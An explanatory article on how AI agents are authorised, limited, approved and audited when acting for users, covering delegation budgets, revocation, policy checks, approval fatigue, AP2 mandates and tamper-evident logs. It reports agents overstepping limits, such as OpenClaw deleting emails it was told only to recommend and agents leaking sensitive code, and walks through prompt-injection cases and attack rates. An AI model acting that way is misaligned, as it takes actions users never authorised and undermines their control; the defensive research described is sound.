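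Some designs combine the two methods. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for AI agents, takes each sub-agent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also charges every purchase to the parent. *FactGate* (2026) applies a shared counter to private data. A task and all its sub-tasks share one ledger of disclosed facts, and a fact that both a task and its sub-task request counts only once.

Zhu and Wang prove that no design lets sub-agents that have lost contact with each other all keep spending from a common pool without some risk of overspending. Money that must remain available during an outage therefore has to be divided among the sub-agents in advance.

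Lost replies can cause overspending in a less obvious way. Suppose the food sub-agent reserves $180 and places its order, but the shop's confirmation never arrives. After a few minutes, the parent treats the order as failed and returns the $180 to the counter. The decorations sub-agent then spends the full $300. If the food order did go through, the total is $480, although every step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until there is proof of what happened, even if that ties it up indefinitely.

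Retrying the order is risky for the same reason. Ordinary programs attach the same reference number to each attempt so the shop can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent may respond to a failure by changing the order, splitting it or going to another shop, and then the numbers no longer match.

### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a permission, but it often doesn't match how long the task takes. A token may still be valid hours after the task is done, or may expire halfway through. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying permissions to the task as well as to a time limit, for example with a maximum number of uses. If software asks for renewal too often, people get tired of the requests and grant broad permissions to stop them.

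Revocation is harder when agents have passed permission on to other agents. Suppose the party's food planner and decorations planner both use the same payment sub-agent, which uses a fraud checker. The principal then decides to stop the food planner from ordering payments. Cutting off everything below the food planner would also disable the payment sub-agent and the fraud checker, which the decorations planner still needs. Revocation might also miss an agent that should lose access, for example if another company runs the fraud checker and the system can revoke permissions only within its own organisation.

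Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact rule. They draw the delegations as arrows in a graph G, starting from the principal. Let reach(G) be every agent that someone can get to by following the arrows. If the principal withdraws the arrow e, the agents that should lose their permission are

reach(G) − reach(G without e).

An agent loses permission only if every route to it used the withdrawn arrow. The payment sub-agent keeps its permission because the route through the decorations planner is still intact.

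A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. Withdrawing only one planner's delegation to the payment sub-agent would cut off nobody, but withdrawing both planners' delegations would cut off the payment sub-agent and the fraud checker. A system that calculated the two effects separately and added them would revoke nothing.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building AI agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent, so the problem can arise in practice. Their rule preserved access in all 320 cases where cutting off everything downstream would have disabled a shared agent by mistake. Under the rule, one surviving route is enough, so it would need changing where two people must both approve. It also leaves open how quickly news of a withdrawal reaches everyone who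 needs it.

Revoking an authorisation cannot undo actions already taken under it. Zhou and Zhang note that revocation can block future reads of a file but cannot recall information someone has already received. Cancelling a submitted payment order requires the cooperation of the service processing it.

### Current designs for AI agents

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let software request more specific permission than a general right to place orders. The request can include structured details of the transaction, such as the shop, the item and the maximum price. Surapani and colleagues see this as progress but not a full solution, because somebody still has to turn "restock the fridge" into those details.

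*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft a policy from the user's request. The policy lists the allowed tools and the values each may take. An ordinary program outside the model then makes the final decision by comparing every tool call with the policy and blocking any that does not match.

The policy can change during the task. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a wider policy that allows reading messages and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by fixed rules, finds that the new policy permits more than the old one, so the change needs approval. Once the AI agent has looked up the user's Slack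 name, the model limits posts to that recipient. This change takes effect automatically because it only narrows the policy. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if that instruction fools the model, adding permission to send email would widen the policy and therefore need approval.

Muruaga's design adds a record of each session, with budgets for factors such as irreversible actions and the length of the delegation chain, and checks each new action against earlier ones. It can therefore stop an AI agent that has read a confidential document from emailing an outsider, even if the agent is allowed to do each separately. The record covers one session at a time, so an attacker can evade the check by splitting the two steps between sessions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises a related concern that permissions spread across several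 AI agents in a company may combine to allow something no single agent could do.

These designs put the check outside the model because the model may not follow an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". The best place for the check is less clear. Surapani and colleagues say that a check close to the model can take the whole task into account but is easier to bypass than one close to the bank or the file store, which may rely only on a credential. They recommend checks in several places.

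Details of a limit can also be lost when one part of a system passes it to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an AI agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service validates the credential and would deliver any message to any recipient.

### What the limits achieve, and what they cost

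Shi et al. and Muruaga tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives AI agents office, banking, travel and chat tasks with attacks planted in the task material. They also used two other collections of attacks, ASB and InjecAgent.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
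| Muruaga, AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Muruaga, AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga, AgentDojo: altering or adding entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Muruaga, InjecAgent: single harmful acts | 100% | 60.4% |

The starting rates differ because the studies used different methods. Shi and colleagues tested how a real model, GPT-4o, responded to the planted text. Muruaga assumed the attack had already fooled the model and inserted the harmful request directly. Shi and colleagues also approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

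The last row shows the main weakness of scope. If an AI agent may make payments, a rule about kinds of action will allow bad payments as well as good ones, a problem the next section discusses. The results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

The checks took less than a millisecond, but they stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga ran 949 pairings of a task with a planted attack, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. Banking tasks had the largest drop under the stricter setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The completion rate for travel tasks did not fall when approval was possible.

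Shi and colleagues, by contrast, report that their AI agents remained about as useful as before. Part of the difference may come from the test conditions. Muruaga ran an earlier version of Progent, with hand-written policies, in the same set-up as Muruaga's own design. It completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% without any limits. Under those conditions, Progent therefore seems to have lowered completion rates by 8 or 9 points, about as much as Muruaga's design did.

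Both sets of results come from artificial tasks. They provide little evidence about how often attacks occur in ordinary use, or how well the limits would hold against an attacker who studies them and keeps trying.

### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

Critics of fixed limits argue that an AI agent is useful because nobody has to plan its steps. In the example of Alice's email, the user could not have known which tools the task needed before the agent opened the email. Critics say a list of permitted tools drawn up beforehand will either block useful work or allow far too much.

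Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, accept that listing every allowed operation is infeasible. They would instead limit which resources the software can use, building on the organisation's existing rules. An employee's software assistant might take on that employee's access to documents, with the added restriction that it may edit proposals but not budgets. This saves much work, but the employee's own access may already be much too broad, so most of the protection has to come from the added restriction.

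Zhou and Zhang question the idea that a task requires one fixed set of permissions. An AI agent that has to analyse some records might send them to an outside service or process them locally. If both plans would produce an adequate report, the agent can process the records locally and doesn't need permission to disclose them. Zhou and Zhang suggest first giving the agent limited permission to explore. It would then look for a plan that fits within its existing limits, and ask for more permission only if it found none.

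Software can ask for approval as needs arise, which is workable if it happens rarely. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. But people used to approving nearly every request may not examine even those few closely.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that an AI agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing would draw on a budget that refills gradually, and stronger permissions would use more of it. In their illustration, the weight is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. The model could see these weights while planning and return permissions it no longer needed.

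The price would also rise as the AI agent approached a dangerous combination of exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send information out. Having one of these would multiply the price by 1.5, and having two would multiply it by 3. The system would never allow all three, and it would count what the AI agent had already read, even if the agent had since given up that access. Under this rule, the AI agent in the GitHub attack could not have published anything after reading both the public repository and the private ones. The scheme is only a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether models would respond sensibly to the prices.

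## Permission and instruction: acts that are allowed but not wanted

In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that it deleted emails from her inbox anyway. It could delete them because she had given it access to the inbox, but it did not have her permission. Ability is what the software's tools and credentials make possible, permission is what the principal has allowed, and the principal's wish is what they would choose if they knew the circumstances.

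What software is permitted to do, what it is instructed to do and what its principal wants can differ in several ways. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent deletes only promotions. The user might well have agreed to every deletion, but she had asked only for suggestions. The opposite case, in which the software is permitted to do something its principal does not want, is harder to catch because a permission check compares a request with recorded limits, and people record only some of what they want.

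A permission check can miss a wish that the principal has stated clearly. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an AI agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request passes. Hossain and colleagues propose a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so the raw rows remain traceable even in a file with a different name. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's instructions. For one AI agent, blocking the steps the monitor flagged cut the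 rate of harmful results from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### The wrong holiday

The monitor can enforce only what the user has stated. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines someone who asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user had authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered.

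These are different kinds of mistake. If the user gave the dates, the agent misread a plain instruction. Perhaps nobody mentioned the distance to the beach. The baggage offer was a trade-off the family would have refused if asked. The nonrefundable tickets made the first mistake hard to undo.

Wagman notes that permissions for AI agents still centre on price, timing and product details. A fuller instruction would add the user's priorities, the trade-offs they reject and the situations in which the software must ask. An ordinary program can check some of these additions much more easily than others.

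| Part of the instruction | Example | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | At most $5,000, from 1 to 8 August | Yes |
| Unacceptable trade-offs | No fare without checked bags, however cheap | Yes, if the airline lists baggage in a standard form |
| When to ask | Nothing nonrefundable without approval | Yes, if the seller states its refund terms clearly |
| Priorities | A short walk to the beach matters more than a large room | Partly: it can measure the walk, but not decide what a shorter one is worth |
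| Purpose | A restful week for two tired parents | No |

The first three rows would have blocked the flights and the baggage offer. The hotel would still have been allowed, unless the family had thought to set a maximum distance.

Wagman also wants sellers and payment firms to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing the user's private instructions. This matters in bargaining because an airline that knows a family's whole budget can raise its price to match.

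### Why every instruction has gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it settles what should happen in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that people can rarely write one, and that the goals they give AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee everything, and writing down even the foreseeable cases takes time. Some things that matter are hard to describe, or hard for an outsider to verify. People may also leave a point open because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

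Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human worker with the same contract will walk round it, knowing that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or embarrassment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers can solve this by listing the right norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need.

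Today's language models have learned much of this common sense from text, and would probably avoid damaging the vase. They are less certain to guess what a particular family wants from a holiday.

Under American agency law, filling gaps in the principal's instructions is part of a human agent's job, because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the test for a reasonable belief. If the agent knows what the principal meant by a phrase, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context.

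Authority can also end without anyone withdrawing it. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, it ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A human travel agent told last week to book a resort should not do so if a hurricane has since closed it, although a payment token issued last week would still work.

By this standard, a human agent who knew the dates would have had no actual authority to book the wrong weekend, even though the payment system treated the booking as authorised. Whether the agent would have had authority to book the hotel is less clear, because a reasonable agent might not have realised how much the beach mattered. Authorisation therefore requires less in a payment system than in agency law, where it depends partly on the principal's wishes.

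Making more of an instruction checkable does not always help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research showing that when a job has several parts, rewarding the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, an AI agent that tries to save as much money as possible may choose a distant hotel. A fixed budget carries less of this risk, because the software gains nothing by spending far below it.

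### Loyalty and paid placement

A human agent may not use gaps in their instructions to benefit themselves. Under the Restatement, the duty of loyalty forbids an agent to take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work. The principal can consent, but only to a specific act or type of act, and only after the agent discloses the important facts. A travel agent who secretly takes payment from a hotel for a booking breaches this duty even if the hotel is pleasant and within the budget.

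AI agents may be easy to steer in this way. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports that researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 language models on flight booking. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored option in over half of cases. The test does not establish how often real shopping services do this. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026. However, Wagman expects business models to change.

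A program cannot owe a duty of loyalty, so Genasci Smith and colleagues would place one on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, especially in areas such as finance and health care. They think disclosure alone is too weak, because a user who learns of a commission still cannot see which options the software rejected. In the United States, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would prohibit AI agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense, but he had not introduced it by August 2026. Existing British law may go further. The law firm CMS argues in *AI shopping agents* that hidden paid promotion is a misleading commercial practice if it leads the average consumer to buy something they otherwise would not.

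American courts have not always found a duty of loyalty where customers expected one. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses a 2013 case about Priceline, a travel website that let customers bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. The court held that Priceline was not the customers' agent, partly because they had no control over the search after they submitted a bid. On this reasoning, courts could decide either way about AI agents, because one that takes new instructions halfway through a task gives its user more control than Priceline did, while one that buys within seconds gives about as little.

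A provider might also be able to limit the duty by contract. DeMott describes an auction house that privately promised a bidder he could return a painting if an expert decided it was not by Theodore Rousseau. The sellers lost their case because their contract gave the auction house sole discretion over cancelling sales. Terms of service that give a provider sole discretion over how it ranks hotels might have a similar effect.

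### How often AI agents exceed their instructions

Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. They left the forbidden act technically possible to test whether the agents would avoid it without being blocked. The agents committed the forbidden act in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, settings and supporting software. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code there, then reports the correct fix.

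Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference (19.1%, against 19.3% with less). In matched pairs of tasks, the agents exceeded their instructions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%), so attackers were not the main cause. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents exceed their instructions because extra access looks useful for finishing the job.

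Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to exceed what they authorised. This rate seems too high for everyday use, because the tasks studied come from situations already known to cause trouble. But the count includes only the kinds of overreach listed in advance for each task, so it may miss others.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their instructions in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% of runs by agents that did not. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject of the task, though asking may partly reflect caution rather than cause it.

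Models that choose to ask when judging an action often fail to ask when carrying it out. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, showed ten models a proposed action and let them choose whether to go ahead, ask or refuse, then gave them the same situations as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked less often when doing the task, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But when written rules settled the matter, the three models tested on them chose correctly at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason for principals to state limits explicitly wherever they can think of them.

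People also disagree about what an instruction permits. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, the user asks only for a report on calendar conflicts, and the proposed action is to move a meeting. Across 12 scenarios in which the user had asked for less than the proposed action, 52.8% of the human votes were in favour of acting. The only voters were three computer-science students, but some users would evidently welcome actions that others would consider overreach.

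### Asking for approval

ChatGPT Wallet deals with this uncertainty by asking the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects the requirement to disappear, because software that needs approval for each purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". The user could instead approve a plan or a budget.

| What the user approves | For the holiday | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each act | Every booking before payment | The user stops reading, or the request omits the distance to the beach |
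| A plan | Dates, flights and hotel together | The terms change later, as when the airline removes the bags |
| A budget | $5,000 | Any bad purchase within the budget |

Approving each act becomes impractical when there are many. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of an AI agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes in seconds. The paper warns that people will start approving requests by reflex, and recommends that they set general limits or approve an overall aim instead. It does not measure reflexive approval, but newer studies do.

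Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the single actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the program and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

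Anthropic published these results to support making the automatic check the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers did worse as they handled more requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also describe clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure.

The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them more carefully, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. *Waypoint* (2026) cites another system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, and research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at points during a task took 13.54% less time than confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants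 preferred it.

An approval request can also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved requests that showed a command but not its effect. Hossain and colleagues tested more informative requests with 80 volunteers. The volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with an ordinary request, 32.5% when they could also see the original instruction and a full log, and 24.2% when the screen also stated the consequence, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice rows. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The typical decision also took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for an ordinary request, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests.

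Standing rules reduce the number of approval requests but can also let more unrequested actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The rules cut approval requests from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, against 60% for the group that reviewed every action. People had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

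Some of those approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people in the rules group who received a request to call the airport and confirm the flight agreed to it, and many were probably glad of the suggestion. It is harder to see why 17 of 29 people in that group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of 34 in the group whose approval was needed for every action. Setting the rules may have already made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

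## Evidence that an act was authorised

An approval is of little use in a dispute unless someone can show what the principal approved. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it?* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, imagines a customer who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The customer disputes the charge, and each company produces its records.

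| Company | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | An order came through the customer's account | That the customer wanted the order |
| The agent's provider | The customer's instruction was not to buy | That this order came from that task |
| The payment service | A charge for the shirt went through | Who or what decided to buy it |

All three sets of records may be accurate without settling the dispute. The customer might have gone back and ordered the shirt by hand, or told the agent in a later conversation to buy it. The records don't rule out either possibility, because nothing in them connects the charge to the task of finding a shirt.

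The shop did nothing obviously wrong. The customer may have connected the agent to the shop through OAuth weeks earlier, and the resulting token still permitted purchases. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems. The companies may also identify the agent and the customer differently. The shop may recognise the agent's provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may list the customer under another name.

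### What an investigator would need to know

An investigator would want to know who the principal was, which agent acted, what its task and limits were, and what it did and in what order. Luitel sets out five conditions for answering these questions. In the shirt example, they would work roughly as follows.

- A link between account, agent and task: the provider signs a record that names all three, so the shop and the payment service can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it.
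- Limits for that task: the agent may search for 15 minutes, may not buy anything and may not pass purchasing power to another agent. The customer approves these limits before the agent starts, and the provider keeps the original request in case the translation was wrong.
- Linkage across systems: a random reference number, unique to the task, travels with every request and appears in each company's records.
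- A check before each act: at checkout, the shop compares the order with the signed limits and refuses it.
- Records whose alteration shows: each company stores its entries in a way that reveals later changes.

Only the check at checkout would have stopped the purchase, but it depends on the first two conditions, since the shop cannot enforce a limit it has never received. The reference number gives no permission by itself. The signed record has to include it, or an agent could attach one task's number to a purchase for another.

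### Acting as someone and acting for someone

The shop in Luitel's case could not tell whether the customer or the software had placed the order. Security engineers distinguish between impersonation, in which software uses its principal's identity and services cannot tell the two apart, and delegation, in which the software keeps its own identity and openly acts for the principal. Impersonation in this sense need not involve fraud, because a person who gives an AI agent a password has agreed to let it use their identity.

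An internet standard from 2020, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), supports both. With delegation, it works like this:

1. The AI agent holds a subject token, which represents the principal, and an actor token, which identifies the agent.
2. It sends both to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and names the shop it wants to use.
3. The server checks the tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this principal. The subject token can include a list of permitted actors.
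4. The server issues a new token with the principal as its subject and the agent in a separate field for the actor.
5. The shop reads both fields and can record that the agent placed the order for the principal.

If the agent sends only the subject token, the new token will usually name only the principal, which is impersonation.

When one agent passes work to another, the actor fields can nest, with the current agent on the outside and earlier ones inside, so an investigator can see the delegation chain. But the standard requires a service to consider only the principal and the current agent when deciding whether to allow a request. The earlier names are informational, so a suspicious agent earlier in the chain does not by itself cause the service to refuse the request.

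A token of this kind would prove that an agent, rather than the customer, placed the order for the shirt. But it would not prove that the agent was supposed to buy anything, because the token might grant only a general permission to place orders.

### Signing the delegation itself

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding a record of the delegation. They build on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The principal logs in to an identity provider and registers the AI agent there. A service that deals with the agent can then check three tokens:

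- The user's ID token, which the identity provider signs, identifies the principal.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the principal signs, contains hashes of the other two. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data, and any change to the data changes it. The token also holds the limits, an expiry time and, if needed, an address where services can report what the agent did.

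A description of the agent may matter as much as its permissions. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient file, including a specialist's spoken video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the doctor overlooks. The agent had permission to see everything it opened. If the portal had received information that the agent could not process video, it could have requested that a person review the recording.

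Filling in the limits correctly is the harder problem. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the rules from the principal's request, as in Progent, and that the principal review them. They acknowledge that people may miss subtle errors, especially in long policies. If the principal asks to exclude financial folders but one with an uninformative name ends up on the permitted list, the principal's signature will make its inclusion look deliberate.

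Verifiable credentials are an alternative to relying on one identity provider. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three parties. An issuer, such as a regulator or an auditor, signs claims about someone or something. The holder stores the signed credential, and a verifier, such as a shop, checks it before allowing access. For example, a company could issue a credential stating that a particular AI agent may order office supplies, and a supplier could check the signature without asking the company about each order.

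These credentials often use decentralised identifiers, which software can generate from a public key without a central registrar. Ramil and colleagues think these identifiers suit AI agents, because people can copy or retire agents within seconds on many unrelated platforms. But according to South and colleagues, developers have much more experience renewing and revoking OpenID tokens, and would have to rebuild those functions for verifiable credentials.

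Neither approach proves which model is running. Ramil and colleagues point out that someone can register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace its model with a malicious one, while keeping the same keys and credentials. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. This might catch a crude replacement, but a model that behaves normally until it sees a valuable payment could be hard to detect.

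### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is the most detailed public design for applying these ideas to purchases. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Each can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular basket.

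AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of trainers. The agent may buy one pair of a named model from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. If the user will be away when the agent buys them, the process is as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a phone's wallet app, displays the limits and asks for a fingerprint or other proof of identity. It then signs both mandates, which include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
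3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of the contents and the price, $199.
4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's statement and a hash of the open mandate they rely on.
5. The user's wallet or card provider checks that the payment is within the limits and releases a payment token that works only for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment.
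7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, each with a hash of the mandate it answers.

If the user is present at checkout, they approve the exact basket, and the open mandates are unnecessary.

The hashes also establish the order of events without relying on anyone's clock. Nobody can include the hash of a document that does not exist yet, so the closed mandates must have come after the shop's statement and the open mandates, and the receipts after the closed mandates. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates each hash and checks each signature. A mismatch means someone has altered a document or combined documents from different purchases.

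AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and ordinary code must perform all the checks. A fooled agent could still choose a bad product within the limits, but it could not produce a valid mandate for a $500 purchase that exceeded them.

However, the agent might buy two pairs of shoes. The specification forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt, but an agent that has been fooled might break this rule. The documentation suggests using ordinary code to guard the agent's signing key, and it allows but does not require payment companies to reject duplicates. If neither safeguard worked, a $200 mandate could pay for $398 of shoes, much as two sub-agents with separate limits could overspend a shared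 budget.

Luitel writes that AP2 meets some of the five conditions. It matches them fairly closely for a purchase, but less closely for everything that leads up to it.

| Condition | How AP2 handles it |
|---|---|
| Link between account, agent and task | A signed mandate contains the agent's key and the purchase it may make |
| Limits for the task | Open mandates list shops, products, amounts and an expiry time |
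| Linkage across systems | The same basket hash appears in both closed mandates |
| Check before each act | The shop and the payment companies check before the payment goes through |
| Records whose alteration shows | Signatures protect mandates and receipts, but not the earlier conversation or searches |

The customer in the shirt case never approved a purchase, so no mandate would exist and a shop that required one would refuse the order. AP2 therefore does not need a rule against buying. But the agent could still buy without approval at a shop that does not use AP2, or with a saved card on an ordinary website.

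### Tamper-evident logs

If a customer tells an agent not to buy a shirt, the record of that instruction is in the provider's log, which the provider can normally edit. This is a problem if the customer's dispute is with the provider. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, notes that American payment law does not settle disputes between users and providers over whether an agent exceeded its authority. The outcome depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist."

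A tamper-evident log makes later edits visible by chaining hashes. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the entries and H is the hash function, each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

Suppose the first entry is the customer's request, the second is the approved limits, the third is the search and the fourth is the order. If the provider later removes "do not buy it" from the first entry, its hash, h₁, changes, and so do h₂, h₃ and h₄. The provider could recalculate all four hashes to hide the edit, so others can detect it only if someone else already has a copy of the original h₄. The provider could send the latest hash to the customer after each task or publish it, perhaps on a blockchain.

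Checking one entry in a simple chain can require checking every later entry. Large logs therefore often arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. The log's owner can then prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries by supplying only about 20 hashes. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to help catch wrongly issued website certificates.

These methods reveal changes but do not prevent them. They cannot show that an entry was true when the provider wrote it or recover an event that nobody recorded. Luitel's shared reference number would help identify missing entries, because an order in the shop's log should have a counterpart in the provider's. A dishonest provider could also show different versions of its log to different people, who would discover this only by comparing hashes.

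A complete log for an AI agent would be large. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons recommends keeping the agent's inputs and outputs, each payment instruction and a timestamped trace of every decision step. The inputs, outputs and payment instructions are straightforward to record, but the trace is harder to interpret because a language model's written reasons do not always reflect what led to its decision.

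### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a private key signed exactly this data, but if the key is stored on a phone, the signature does not prove who was holding the phone. Malicious software on the phone might also show the user a $20 shirt while submitting a $2,000 order to be signed. Special hardware can stop an attacker from copying the key, but the attacker may not need a copy if the phone will sign whatever it receives.

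AP2 permits the agent's provider to sign the mandates with its own key, rather than the user's, after obtaining the user's approval. This is simpler because users do not need their own credentials. But the signature then proves only that the provider claims to have obtained approval, so it adds little evidence if the user denies giving it.

A signature also does not prove that the principal understood the request. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, most people approved a plainly dangerous command. Signatures would have made those approvals easier to prove, but no better informed. Under AP2, an agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants before it shops without the user present. This should catch some misunderstandings, provided that the user reads it.

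Finally, a signature is not evidence of good judgement. Every mandate and receipt could have been in order for the family's hotel 40 minutes from the beach.

### Privacy

Records that let an investigator reconstruct a purchase can also let companies track a customer. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider involved in every login could see which services a person's AI agents use and build a detailed profile. The provider could give each service a different pseudonym for the same person, but this complicates the system. Even Luitel's random reference number links activity across companies, so he would keep it short-lived and show it only to companies involved in the task.

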